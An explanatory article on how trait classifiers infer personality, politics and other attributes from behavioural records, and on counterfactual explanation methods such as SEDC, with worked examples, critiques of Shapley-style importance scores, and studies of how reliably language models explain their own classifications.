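# Counterfactual explanations of individual classifications, and what their differences between people imply

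## How people are classified from records of their behaviour

Psychological profiling uses software to infer what people are like from records of their behaviour, such as purchases, pages liked on a social network, or posts. The software is a trait classifier, a model that assigns people to classes such as "high neuroticism", "conservative" or "poor credit risk". The person whose records it processes is the data subject. Experts are people with some knowledge of the field, such as psychologists or recruiters, who use or check its output.

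### From records to features

A classifier takes numbers as input, so someone first has to turn a shopping history or a list of likes into features, each a measured property of the person. This is easy for likes, which can be recorded in a table of ones and zeros. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) collected the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers and built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 pages. A cell held 1 if the person had liked the page and 0 if not.

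Purchase records take more work to prepare. In *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints*, Ramon, Farrokhnia and colleagues (2021) inferred personality from bank transactions. They computed the share of each person's transactions, and the share of their money, that went to each of 285 spending categories. With text, researchers used to sort words into categories with a dictionary such as Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, then give the counts to a model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can instead infer traits from the raw text, as *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes.

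Tables of likes are wide (they have a great many columns) and sparse (almost every cell is zero). The average volunteer in the Facebook study had liked 170 pages, about 0.3% of the columns, and the median was only 68. Ramon and colleagues point out that dropping the rarely used columns generally makes predictions worse, because so many features each carry a little information. Kosinski and colleagues compressed their table using singular-value decomposition, which replaces the original columns with a smaller number of weighted combinations of them, and kept 100 combinations. Each combination mixes a huge number of pages, so its weight in the model reveals little about any single page.

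### Where the "true" trait comes from

To train a model, researchers need people whose class they already know. For personality, that knowledge usually comes from a questionnaire, and the usual questionnaire measures the Big Five, the five broad dimensions on which psychologists most often compare people:

- openness: curiosity and imagination
- conscientiousness: organisation and self-discipline
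- extraversion: sociability and assertiveness
- agreeableness: empathy and cooperativeness
- neuroticism: a tendency to experience unpleasant emotions easily

Respondents rate statements about themselves. The questionnaire that Ramon and colleagues used has six statements per trait, each with five possible answers, and a person's score for a trait is the average of their answers. The scale has no built-in cutoff for a "high" score, so researchers have to choose one. Ramon and colleagues counted roughly the top third of their sample as high. Two people on either side of the cutoff may have answered only one statement differently.

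Kosinski and colleagues labelled users' political views from their Facebook profiles, their sexual orientation from the field where they stated whom they were interested in, and their ethnicity from their profile pictures.

The questionnaire is itself noisy. When the same people took the Facebook study's questionnaire twice, their openness scores had a correlation (r) of only 0.50, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, warn that models of this kind predict self-reported scores, which are not direct measurements of personality. So when researchers call a personality label correct, they nearly always mean that it matches the person's own questionnaire answers.

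### Score, threshold and error

From a person's features the trained model computes a score. In logistic regression, one of the simpler methods and the one that Kosinski and colleagues used for two-way traits, the formula is

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ))

Here the x's are the person's feature values, the w's are weights that the model learned from the training data, and b is a constant. The score s always lies between 0 and 1. Other methods have no single weight per feature; a random forest, for instance, averages the results of many decision trees. In every case, someone must set a threshold, and the people whose scores reach it go into the class.

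A true positive is a person placed in the class who has the trait, and a false positive is one placed in it who does not. Lowering the threshold produces more of both. Because these counts depend heavily on the threshold, researchers often report a measure that does not depend on it, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the trait than to a randomly chosen person who does not. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking.

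In 2013 Kosinski and colleagues reported an AUC of 95% for distinguishing African American from white users, 85% for Democrats from Republicans, and 88% for gay from straight men. The AUC was 60% for predicting whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21.

The AUC measures how well a model ranks people, but readers easily mistake it for the share of people who get the right label. In the Facebook sample, 4.3% of the men counted as gay. Among 1,000 such men, an AUC of 88% roughly allows a threshold that catches 80% of the 43 gay men and wrongly includes 20% of the other 957. The model would then label 34 men correctly as gay and 191 incorrectly, so about 85% of the men it labels gay would be mislabelled.

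### How accurate trait inference is now

The older figures for personality are modest. In 2013 the Facebook likes model's predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or less for the other three traits. A later meta-analysis of social media studies, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five traits. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave Facebook posts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without training them for the task and found an average correlation of 0.29. The language models were about as accurate as the earlier methods but did not need a labelled dataset.

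Results from 2025 and 2026 vary. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, used two models to infer personality from two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians. Even after they averaged repeated runs of both models, the correlations with self-reports ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, found stronger agreement using richer material. They gave seven commercial models people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. Agreement with self-reports matched or exceeded established benchmarks, including the typical agreement between self-ratings and ratings by people who know the person. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, a press article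 about this work, goes further and says that AI may understand readers better than their family does, but it also acknowledges that the study, with a little over 160 participants, did not itself compare the models with friends or relatives.

Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini, without training it for the task, to rate the personality traits of 518 people from interview transcripts, and its best correlation for any trait was only 0.16. When they trained another model, GPT-4.1 mini, on part of the same data, the correlations were 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but it still could not predict openness. The high correlations deserve some caution because they come from a single test set of about 104 people. The interviews also came from five groups, including firefighters, students and patients with multiple sclerosis, who answered different questions. If those groups differ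 in their average traits, part of the correlation could come from the model recognising which group a speaker belongs to.

*Text speaks louder*, a 2025 paper, lists published accuracies from about 0.5, which is chance, to above 0.8. Some of this variation is expected because, as *From direct scoring to cue integration* stresses, accuracy depends on the kind of text, the trait and the measure it is judged against. Some of it comes from flawed data. One popular dataset in this literature consists of posts from a forum for enthusiasts of the Myers-Briggs personality types. According to PsyPost's *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds*, models did well on it largely because users named their own type in their posts, and performance fell sharply once the researchers masked those words.

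Suppose that the questionnaire scores and the model's estimates have a correlation of 0.3, that both follow a normal distribution, and that "high" means the top third of each. Then about 46% of the people whom the model labels high are also high by the questionnaire, and the rest are false positives. Picking people at random would be right 33% of the time. At a correlation of 0.7, about 65% of the "high" labels would be correct.

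Tests that ask for a yes or no give similar results. In *Mind Reading or Misreading*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four small open models judge whether each Big Five trait was present in a text. No combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable, and neuroticism and extraversion were the hardest traits to judge. Adding trait descriptions to the prompt made the models more likely to answer "present", a bias that tends to produce false positives and that overall accuracy can hide. Newer models than those in these studies are now available and may do better, though noise in the questionnaires limits how high the correlations can go.

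Politics is easier to infer than personality. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o whether the writers of posts on non-political topics were Republicans or Democrats. They measured its performance with F1, which combines the share of people labelled as a class who belong to it with the share of that class the model finds. Guessing would score about 0.5. The model scored 0.61 from a user's comments in a single Reddit forum, and 0.80 when the researchers pooled each user's forums and kept only its most confident judgements. On the debating site Debate.org, the pooled score was 0.69. Words associated with confident judgements included cultural references such as Tesla and Taylor Swift. The Reddit users were people whose comments won approval in a partisan forum, so the method would probably be a little less accurate for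 the average citizen.

### Where the inferences go

Advertising is the oldest use of such classifications. Kosinski and colleagues recount how a large American retailer predicted from shopping records which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. They also suggest that an insurer could emphasize security when advertising to neurotic people and potential threats when advertising to calm people.

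In hiring, Ramon and colleagues point to companies that use games or video interviews to measure how well applicants fit jobs, and *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* presents a chatbot that interviews applicants and scores their personality from their answers. For credit, the evidence here is limited to proposals. Tovanich and Centellegher (2021), in *Inferring psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns*, recommended their results for credit scoring, even though they found most of the Big Five hard to infer from bank records. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, predicted income, which also matters to lenders, from likes and posts with a correlation of up to 0.43.

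In health, a false positive and a missed case may both do serious harm. *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* lists mental health screening among current applications, and the trait scores in the study by Wright and colleagues also predicted mental health outcomes.

Profiling also happens without anyone intending to classify people. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had stored in its memory about 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user.

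### Explaining the model and explaining the person

A data subject who learns of a label may want to know where it came from, and so may the expert who has to act on it. Ramon and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which describe how the model classifies people in general, from local explanations, which account for one person's classification.

The most familiar global explanation is a list of top features, and the most famous feature on such a list is probably "Curly Fries". Kosinski and colleagues found that liking the Facebook page "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, along with liking "Science" and "Thunderstorms". They saw no obvious connection between the snack and the trait. A bigger problem is that such a list applies to few people. The 58,466 users in the study liked 170 pages each on average, and the average page had about 178 fans. Ten pages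 of that size reach at most 1,780 people, or 3% of the sample. Popular pages reach more, but the most informative pages need not be popular. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page. For the rest, the predictions relied on pages such as "Britney Spears", which are only moderately indicative but much more popular.

A longer list would cover more people but soon become unreadable, and it still wouldn't show how the features combine. Ramon and colleagues object that a ranking of features does not show which values together put a person in a class, and that some published lists reflect simple correlations in the data, which the model did not necessarily learn. The list does not explain the classification of someone who never liked "Curly Fries", "Science" or "Thunderstorms" but whom the model still places in the high-intelligence class. That person would need to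 know which of their own likes raised their score above the threshold.

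## What a counterfactual rule is and how it is computed

A counterfactual rule is a set of a person's features that, if changed in a stated way, would change the predicted class. To find one, someone alters the person's records, runs the model again and checks whether the class changes. For example, suppose a model places a person in the high-intelligence class. If removing two particular likes would take the person out of that class, but removing either one alone would not, those two likes form a rule for that person.

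The idea goes back to 2014, when Martens and Provost sought to explain, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, why a model had classed a web page as adult content. Advertisers used such models to keep their ads off unsuitable pages. One resulting rule consisted of six words, including "welcome", "enter" and "adult". The model stopped classing the page as adult only when all six words were deleted.

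### The two conditions

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, extended this definition from words to features of any type. Let x be a person's feature values and C(x) the class that the model assigns. Each feature has a reference value, which replaces the person's own value when the feature is "removed". For a word or a like, the reference value is usually zero. Let x(E) be the person's data with every feature in the set E at its reference value. Then E is a counterfactual rule if

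C(x(E)) ≠ C(x)

and if, for every smaller set E′ made up of features from E,

C(x(E′)) = C(x).

A counterfactual rule must meet two conditions. The change it describes must flip the class, and the rule must be irreducible, meaning that if any feature is left out, changing the rest no longer flips the class. Without the second condition, a person's entire purchase history would usually count as an explanation, because a model with no records tends to predict the default class.

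As an example, a small invented model adds up weights for five kinds of purchase: 4 for pets, 3 for subscriptions, 3 for taxis, 2 for fast food and 1 for tobacco. A score of 5 or more puts a person in the class, say "high neuroticism". The reference value is zero, so removing a feature subtracts its weight from the score. Ana spends on pets and subscriptions and scores 7. Ben spends on taxis and fast food and scores 5. Cora spends on all five and scores 13. Without pets, Ana scores 3 and is no longer in the class, so {pets} is a rule for her. Removing both pets and subscriptions also changes her class, but {pets, subscriptions} is not a rule because removing pets alone is enough.

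An irreducible rule is not always the shortest one. A set of four features can be irreducible even if a different set of two would also flip the class. There may also be no rule if the person stays in the class with every feature at its reference value.

Martens and Provost designed their rules to explain why a document was put in the class of interest. They regarded explaining why a document was left out as a different problem, because the answer is usually just that it contained none of the many combinations of words that would have been enough to put it in the class.

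### Removing evidence or finding the nearest point

Martens and Provost fix in advance what a feature changes to, and search for the features to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, leave the new values open as well. They look for the "closest possible world", meaning the smallest change to a person's data that gives the desired outcome. One of their examples is an applicant whom a lender turned down at an income of £30,000 and would have accepted at £45,000. Their wider argument concerns what people need in order to challenge automated decisions, but the method itself is an optimisation problem:

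arg min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, x′ the altered data, f(x′) the model's score for the altered data, and y′ the target score. The squared term is zero when the model's score equals the target. The last term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the altered data and the actual data, and λ sets how much weight missing the target gets relative to that distance. In practice, one solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target.

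The answer depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features k, and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much feature k typically varies between people. Dividing by it makes a $100 change in rent count for less than a $100 change in tobacco, if rents vary more. Adding up absolute differences also tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

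Suppose Ana's features could take any value from 0 to 1, they varied equally, and the target were 4.9, just below the threshold. At the nearest point, subscriptions would be unchanged and pets would fall from 1 to about 0.48. If distance were measured with squared differences instead of absolute ones, both would fall, pets to about 0.66 and subscriptions to about 0.75. Martens and Provost's method would lower pets to zero.

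Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity with a model that predicted law students' first-year grades. One student, with an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an entrance exam score of 39, had a predicted grade slightly above the mean. They looked for the closest values that would have made the prediction exactly average. Using plain squared distance, they got a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they scaled each feature by its spread, they got a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34. For another student, the plain distance led to a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. They caution that a counterfactual has to describe a world that is possible as well as close to the actual one.

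They also criticised Martens and Provost's method as specific to documents, because it only deletes words and does not extend easily to adding words or to continuous quantities. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reject this as a misreading and show that the method works if it allows reference values other than zero. This answers most of the objection, but someone still has to choose those values in advance.

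Removal is the more natural method for likes because a page is either liked or not, so a point with 0.48 of a like is meaningless. Wachter and colleagues handled a yes-or-no feature by solving the problem once for each value and keeping the closer solution, which is easy for one such feature but impractical for 55,814 pages. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019) leaves nearest-point methods out of its comparison of algorithms for this reason.

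### How SEDC finds a rule

Testing every possible set of features, starting with the smallest, is certain to find a shortest rule, but it quickly becomes too slow. In their 2019 comparison, Ramon and colleagues tried it on a user whom a model had classed as male on the basis of 34 films. The shortest rule contained six films, and finding it took almost two hours, since there are about 1.7 million ways to pick up to six films out of 34. For a user with 151 films, the program ran out of memory before it found any rule.

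SEDC, short for Search for Explanations for Document Classification, is Martens and Provost's shortcut. It requires a model that produces a score as well as a class, and it always builds on the most promising set found so far:

1. Set each feature to its reference value, one at a time, and run the model each time.
2. If one of these changes flips the class, stop and return that feature. If several do, prefer the one that leaves the lowest score.
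3. If none does, take the set with the lowest score so far, add each remaining feature to it in turn, and run the model on each enlarged set.
4. Repeat step 3 until the class flips or the search reaches a limit on time or size.

This version, from the 2019 comparison, stops at the first rule. Martens and Provost's original runs for up to 30 rounds and lists every rule it finds.

Ana's score is 3 without pets and 4 without subscriptions. Both are below 5, and SEDC returns {pets} because 3 is lower. Ben's score is 2 without taxis and 3 without fast food, so the result is {taxis}. Cora's search takes three rounds:

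| Round | Features removed, and the score that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | pets 9; subscriptions 10; taxis 10; fast food 11; tobacco 12 |
| 2 | pets and subscriptions 6; pets and taxis 6; pets and fast food 7; pets and tobacco 8 |
| 3 | pets, subscriptions and taxis 3; pets, subscriptions and fast food 4; pets, subscriptions and tobacco 5 |

No single removal brings Cora's score below 5, so SEDC builds on the removal of pets, which leaves the lowest score. In the second round subscriptions and taxis tie, and the search picks subscriptions because it comes first in the data. In the third round it returns {pets, subscriptions, taxis}, although Cora has other valid rules. The search takes 12 runs of the model, against 25 for testing every set of up to three features. The savings grow quickly with the number of features. For the user with 34 films, a search that never had to backtrack would reach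 a set of six films in 189 runs.

For a model that only adds up weights, Martens and Provost proved that the first rule SEDC finds is always as short as possible. Cora's case shows why. Removing her two largest weights, 4 and 3, still leaves 6, and no other pair removes more, so no pair can change her classification. The proof also covers logistic regression, because its score rises whenever the weighted sum does.

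SEDC has no such guarantee for models in which features interact, such as random forests. A different, shorter rule may exist, and the rule that SEDC finds may contain an unnecessary feature. Martens and Provost therefore added a final step that tests whether a smaller part of the rule would suffice, though they never saw a case that required it. They also tried swapping words in and out to find shorter rules. This shortened the rule by one word in fewer than 1% of cases and could take two hours per explanation.

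The simpler 2019 version is not guaranteed to produce irreducible rules. In the later study of spending and personality, Ramon and colleagues applied SEDC to random forests and defined a rule only as a set of features whose change flips the class. Some of their rules for neuroticism may therefore include an unnecessary feature. If so, two people whose rules would be identical once unnecessary features were removed could appear to have different ones.

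Users can also steer the search by giving each feature a cost. The method of Fernández-Loría and colleagues then looks for the largest fall in score per unit of cost. If giving up pets cost Ana 2 and giving up subscriptions cost 1, the ratios would be 4/2 = 2 and 3/1 = 3, so the search would return {subscriptions} instead of {pets}. An infinite cost keeps a feature such as sex out of the rules, which is sensible when the rule is meant as advice. The absence of sex from such a rule is therefore not evidence that the model ignores it.

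### What the features change to

A different reference value can produce a different rule from the same model and data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show this with a simulated lender that turned down applicants whose predicted chance of default was above 23%. One applicant had asked for $28,000. With the average applicant as the reference, the size of the loan was enough to explain the refusal, since it was $16,122 above average. The researchers then used the values expected for similar applicants whom the lender would have approved. The loan was only $123 larger than expected, but the applicant's income was $32,568 lower, and low income became the only rule.

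Both rules describe the model correctly. The average may suit an investor who wants to know why a loan looks risky. An applicant probably learns more from a comparison with similar people who got loans.

Ana's rule is just as easy to change. Suppose the reference value is the median in the training data instead of zero, and most people spend something on pets. The median for pets is then 1, which is already Ana's value, so removing pets does nothing. If the other four medians are zero, SEDC now returns {subscriptions} for Ana, which leaves a score of 4. Cora's rule grows to {subscriptions, taxis, fast food, tobacco}, because removing all four is the only way to get below 5 while leaving pets unchanged.

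A reference value above zero also allows a rule to include something the person did not do. Suppose the model has a sixth feature, clothing, with a weight of −4, and most people buy clothes but Ana doesn't. Replacing her value with the median lowers her score from 7 to 3. The rule becomes "if you had bought clothes, the model would not have put you in the class." With zero as the reference value, clothing could never appear in Ana's rule, because her value is already zero.

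This happens with real data too. Ramon and colleagues used medians for their spending data, and among their published examples, the rule for the person with the highest neuroticism score has five features. To leave the class, this person would have had to spend less often on electronics, insurance and shops, and more often on clothing and restaurants. With Facebook likes, the choice between zero and the median makes almost no difference, because practically every page is liked by fewer than half the users and so has a median of zero.

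Using medians causes a problem in spending data because many of the features are shares of a person's transactions, which must add up to 100%. Setting one share to the median and leaving the rest unchanged breaks the total, so the model classifies a set of shares that nobody could have. The class still flips, but a real person with a smaller share in one category would have a larger share in another.

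The phrase "less often" also leaves out how much less. SEDC tested one value, the median, and a smaller reduction might not have been enough. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) formally distinguish explanations that identify what must change from explanations that specify what it must change to. In their example, a classifier recommends an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it recommends the cinema. "If it had not been freezing, the answer would have been different" is false, because the classifier would still recommend the cinema on a mild day. "If it had been hot, the answer would have been different" is true, because the classifier would then recommend the beach. Amgoud and Cooper also prove that no method can satisfy all nine of their conditions for a good counterfactual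 at once.

For yes-or-no features such as likes, the two forms are equivalent because the feature has only one other value. A rule about spending is incomplete without its reference values. Ramon and colleagues ask researchers to state clearly how they define a change.

### Rules and importance scores

The best-known alternatives to counterfactual rules give each feature a number for its contribution to one person's score. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many randomly altered copies of the person's data, records the model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to those scores. The weights are the explanation. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the person's features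 one at a time. With many features there are too many orders to go through, so SHAP uses a sample of them.

In the model for Ana, Ben and Cora, the Shapley values are the weights. Pets has the same importance for Ana and Cora, a value of 4, but removing it takes Ana out of the class and leaves Cora in it, with a score of 9.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed a more extreme case. A model has three yes-or-no features and the score

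A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

A score of 1 or more puts a person in the class. Someone with all three features scores 22, and the Shapley values are 6 for A₁, 6 for A₂ and 10 for A₃. A₃ never affects the decision for anyone, even though its Shapley value makes it look like the most important feature. It adds nothing if a person has neither A₁ nor A₂, and if the person has at least one of them, the score is already 1 or more without A₃. The only counterfactual rule is {A₁, A₂}.

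The same example shows why irreducibility needs checking. SEDC removes A₃ first because this lowers the score from 22 to 2, much further than removing A₁ or A₂ would. It then has to remove A₁ and A₂ as well before the class flips, which gives the set {A₁, A₂, A₃}. Only the final pruning step would show that A₃ was unnecessary.

One could instead compute Shapley values for the decision itself, counting 1 for "in the class" and 0 for "out", but these values still don't determine which removals would change the decision. In the example above, A₃ correctly gets zero, and A₁ and A₂ get 0.5 each. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that a model with the score A₁A₂ gives the same three values, but there removing *either* A₁ or A₂ is enough. They also give a third model in which A₃ gets zero because its positive and negative effects in different orders cancel out, yet removing A₃ alone flips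 the decision.

The problem also appears with the simulated lender. For one refused applicant, only the loan amount and the income could vary, and each had an importance of 0.5. Changing either one alone would have secured the loan. When the lender's threshold was lowered by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant would have had to change both, but the importance values stayed at 0.5. An applicant who saw only those values could not tell whether to change one or both.

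Importance scores are still useful for finding rules. In the 2019 comparison, Ramon and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to rank a person's features, then removed them from the top down until the class flipped. On 13 datasets SEDC was mostly faster, but it was slow for some people and failed to find rules for some nonlinear models. Ramon and colleagues considered the LIME version a good alternative, while the SHAP version had trouble when the class of interest was very rare. Both rankings only give an order in which to try removing features, and the model has to be run again to confirm that a removal flips the class.

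### The model's reasons and the world's causes

Ben's rule is {taxis}, which means that if he had not spent money on taxis, the model would not have put him in the class. This is a causal claim only about the model, and anyone with access to the model can test it by changing the input and looking at the output. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that this makes it much easier to establish than a cause in nature. The rule does not imply that taxis make people neurotic, and it would be just as valid if Ben were the calmest person in the sample and his label were a false positive.

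Wachter and colleagues compare counterfactual explanations to statements about what a person believes. Someone might believe a stranger is trustworthy because the stranger is a Capricorn, and would not believe it otherwise. This explains the belief whether or not astrology is true.

The word "welcome" in Martens and Provost's rule is a sign of adult content because many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. The model had picked up a real regularity, but an owner who deleted the greeting would change the model's score without changing the rest of the site.

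In the same way, a personality model might give weight to taxis because people in cities take more of them and those in the training sample happened to score higher on the questionnaire. Ben's rule doesn't show whether taxis and neuroticism are directly linked, since it involves changing one number and holding the others fixed. A psychologist who reads it as a finding about neurotic people is making a further claim that needs evidence from people, not just from the model.

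### When a language model explains its own classification

When a large language model does the classifying, one can ask it for a counterfactual by asking what would have to be different for it to give another answer. Unlike SEDC, though, a language model can reply without testing whether the change would alter its answer.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, checked how often the replies were right. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, descriptions of people or houses with two to four features each, and asked for predictions such as whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. They ran every possible combination of feature values through each model, at most 1,936 per task, so they knew where its answers changed. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and submitted the altered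 description in a new conversation, where the model could not see its earlier answer.

Models that were simply asked for a counterfactual nearly always proposed changes that flipped the prediction, but the changes were far larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. This flips the prediction but reveals very little about which features of the original house led the model to predict a lower value.

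When prompted for the *smallest* change that would flip the prediction, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of counterfactuals that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across tasks, the models found the smallest change about 15% of the time, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any task.

The reasoning models were almost perfect at working out which of several descriptions was closest to the original, so arithmetic does not explain the failures. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering and found no attempt by the model to predict its own response to the altered description. It often wrote as though another model, one it could not consult, were making the prediction. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

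Larger models look better in a more recent test. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and then to edit each review just enough to reverse their own verdict. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, succeeded 4% of the time, and the largest, with 70 billion, 89%. Among the Qwen models, the rate rose from 12% to 87%. On a second task, judging whether one statement follows from another, the largest models succeeded about 89% and 94% of the time.

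The two results are compatible. Reversing the verdict on a film review is fairly easy, for example by replacing "dull" with "engaging", and Kalyvas and colleagues did not test whether a smaller edit would have been enough. Their success rate therefore measures how often the edits met the first condition for a rule, but not whether they were irreducible. The models in both studies are now old, and current ones may well do better, but even among the largest models in the 2026 test, roughly one explanation in ten was false.

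An explanation can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Kalyvas and colleagues also told the models to first list the words behind their verdict and then change only those. The edits looked more sensible, because they were smaller and more closely matched the words that human readers had marked as important. But they did not reverse the verdict more reliably, and for the largest Qwen model the success rate on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%.

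The remedy is to run the model again on the altered records. Suppose a language model had classed Cora as neurotic by the weights above and gave her spending on pets as the reason. One more run, without that spending, would give a score of 9 and leave her classed as neurotic, which would refute the explanation. Checking a rule with three features takes one run to confirm that the class flips and up to six more to confirm that no smaller part of the rule would flip it.

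With language models, repeating each run with different wording is safer. Mayne and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B one of their prediction tasks in 50 phrasings, and its answers were stable across phrasings except in a narrow band around the point where the prediction flips. The smallest change that flips a prediction tends to fall within that band.

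## Why people in the same class receive different rules

SEDC returns a different rule for each of Ana, Ben and Cora, even though the same five weights put them in the same class. Ramon and colleagues found the same on a larger scale in their 2021 study of spending and personality, where 91.1% of the rules for people their model classed as highly neurotic were unique.

### The spending study

The data came from 6,408 users of an American savings app who had filled in a Big Five questionnaire. Ramon and colleagues turned a year of each user's bank transactions into 578 features. Of these, 570 are the two shares for each of the 285 spending categories. The other eight, such as average transaction size and the number of categories used, describe spending as a whole. According to the published version of the study, *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Behavioral Data* (2021), the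 median user made 621 transactions in 43 categories.

Random forests predicted the traits better than the other methods the researchers tried, but their AUCs were only about 53% to 64%, where guessing gives 50%. *Explainable AI to Gain Insight into Big Five Personality Predictions*, a 2022 poster by Ramon, Farrokhnia and colleagues about the study, gives the range as 53.4% to 61.8% and calls it "decent". Neuroticism was the easiest trait to predict. Personality predictions from bank data are usually weak. In *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred From Spending?*, an earlier study of 2,193 account holders, predictions of the Big Five had a correlation of only 0.15 with questionnaire scores.

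With medians as reference values, the rules that Ramon and colleagues obtained from SEDC were short, using about 0.3% of the features, or roughly two of 578. For neuroticism, most pairs of people had rules with no features in common. True positives had slightly longer rules than false positives, averaging 2.09 features against 1.79. The correlation between rule length and score was 0.68 for neuroticism and ranged from 0.44 to 0.87 for the other four traits.

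The published paper prints eight of the rules for neuroticism. To leave the class, each person would have had to make all the changes in their row:

| Person | Score | Smaller share of transactions | Smaller share of money | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | computers and electronics, insurance, shops | | more frequent spending on clothing and restaurants |
| B | 0.66 | pets, shops, vets | subscriptions | |
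| C | 0.65 | shops | transfers between own accounts, subscriptions | |
| D | 0.65 | shops | subscriptions | |
| E | 0.65 | food and beverage, PayPal, shops | subscriptions | |
| F | 0.65 | cheques, department stores, shops | | more frequent spending on groceries |
| G | 0.64 | shops, tobacco | subscriptions, tobacco | |
| H | 0.64 | food and beverage, vintage and thrift | department stores, shops, tobacco, vintage and thrift | more frequent spending on clothing, more money on arts and entertainment, less variable amounts |

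No two of these eight rules are the same, but all of them include "Shops" and five include "Subscription". The rules for B, C, E and G each contain person D's entire rule and add something to it: pets and vets for B, account transfers for C, food and PayPal for E, and tobacco for G.

These are the eight people with the highest scores, so they are not a fair sample of the class. Their rules have more than four features on average, about twice as many as usual. The rules also overlap more than usual, with 24 of the 28 pairs sharing at least one feature. A likely reason is that few people can score this high without the model's strongest features, which SEDC tries to remove first. People closer to the threshold can reach their scores with many other combinations of features.

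### What "unique" measures

A percentage of unique rules can mean the number of distinct rules divided by the number of people, or the share of people whose rule nobody else has. If ten people receive rules 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the first measure is 80%, because there are eight distinct rules, and the second is 60%, because six people have a rule to themselves.

The poster states only that "91.1% of the explanations are unique". This could mean that 91.1% of people have a rule that no one else has. If it is instead the number of distinct rules divided by the number of people, the share of people with their own rule is between 82.2% (if the repeated rules all come in pairs) and 91.1% (if they are all copies of a single rule). Either way, the large majority of people have their own rule.

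Sample size has a larger effect on the share of people who receive a unique rule. If a model had only 1,000 possible rules, all equally likely, about 91% of people in a sample of 100 would have a rule to themselves. That share would fall to 37% in a sample of 1,000 and to almost zero in a sample of 10,000. The model would be the same each time, so the percentage is hard to interpret without the sample size.

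The percentage also depends on how finely the researchers divide up behaviour. In this study, spending on shops counts as two features, one for transactions and one for money, so two rules can differ only because they use different features of the same spending. More people would have received identical rules if the study had used 30 broad categories instead of 285, and probably fewer if it had used individual shops as features.

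Uniqueness also treats a near miss and a complete mismatch alike. Jaccard similarity is a better measure of how much two rules have in common. It is the number of features that appear in both rules divided by the number that appear in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity between two rules is 0 if they have no features in common and 1 if they are identical. Ana's rule is {pets}, Ben's is {taxis} and Cora's is {pets, subscriptions, taxis}. Ana's and Ben's rules share no features, so their similarity is 0. Cora's rule shares one feature out of three with each of the others, so the similarity is 1/3 for both of those pairs. All three rules are unique, and the average similarity across the three pairs is 0.22.

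The eight published rules have an average similarity of 0.22. C and D have the most similar rules, at 0.67, because C's rule is D's plus one feature.

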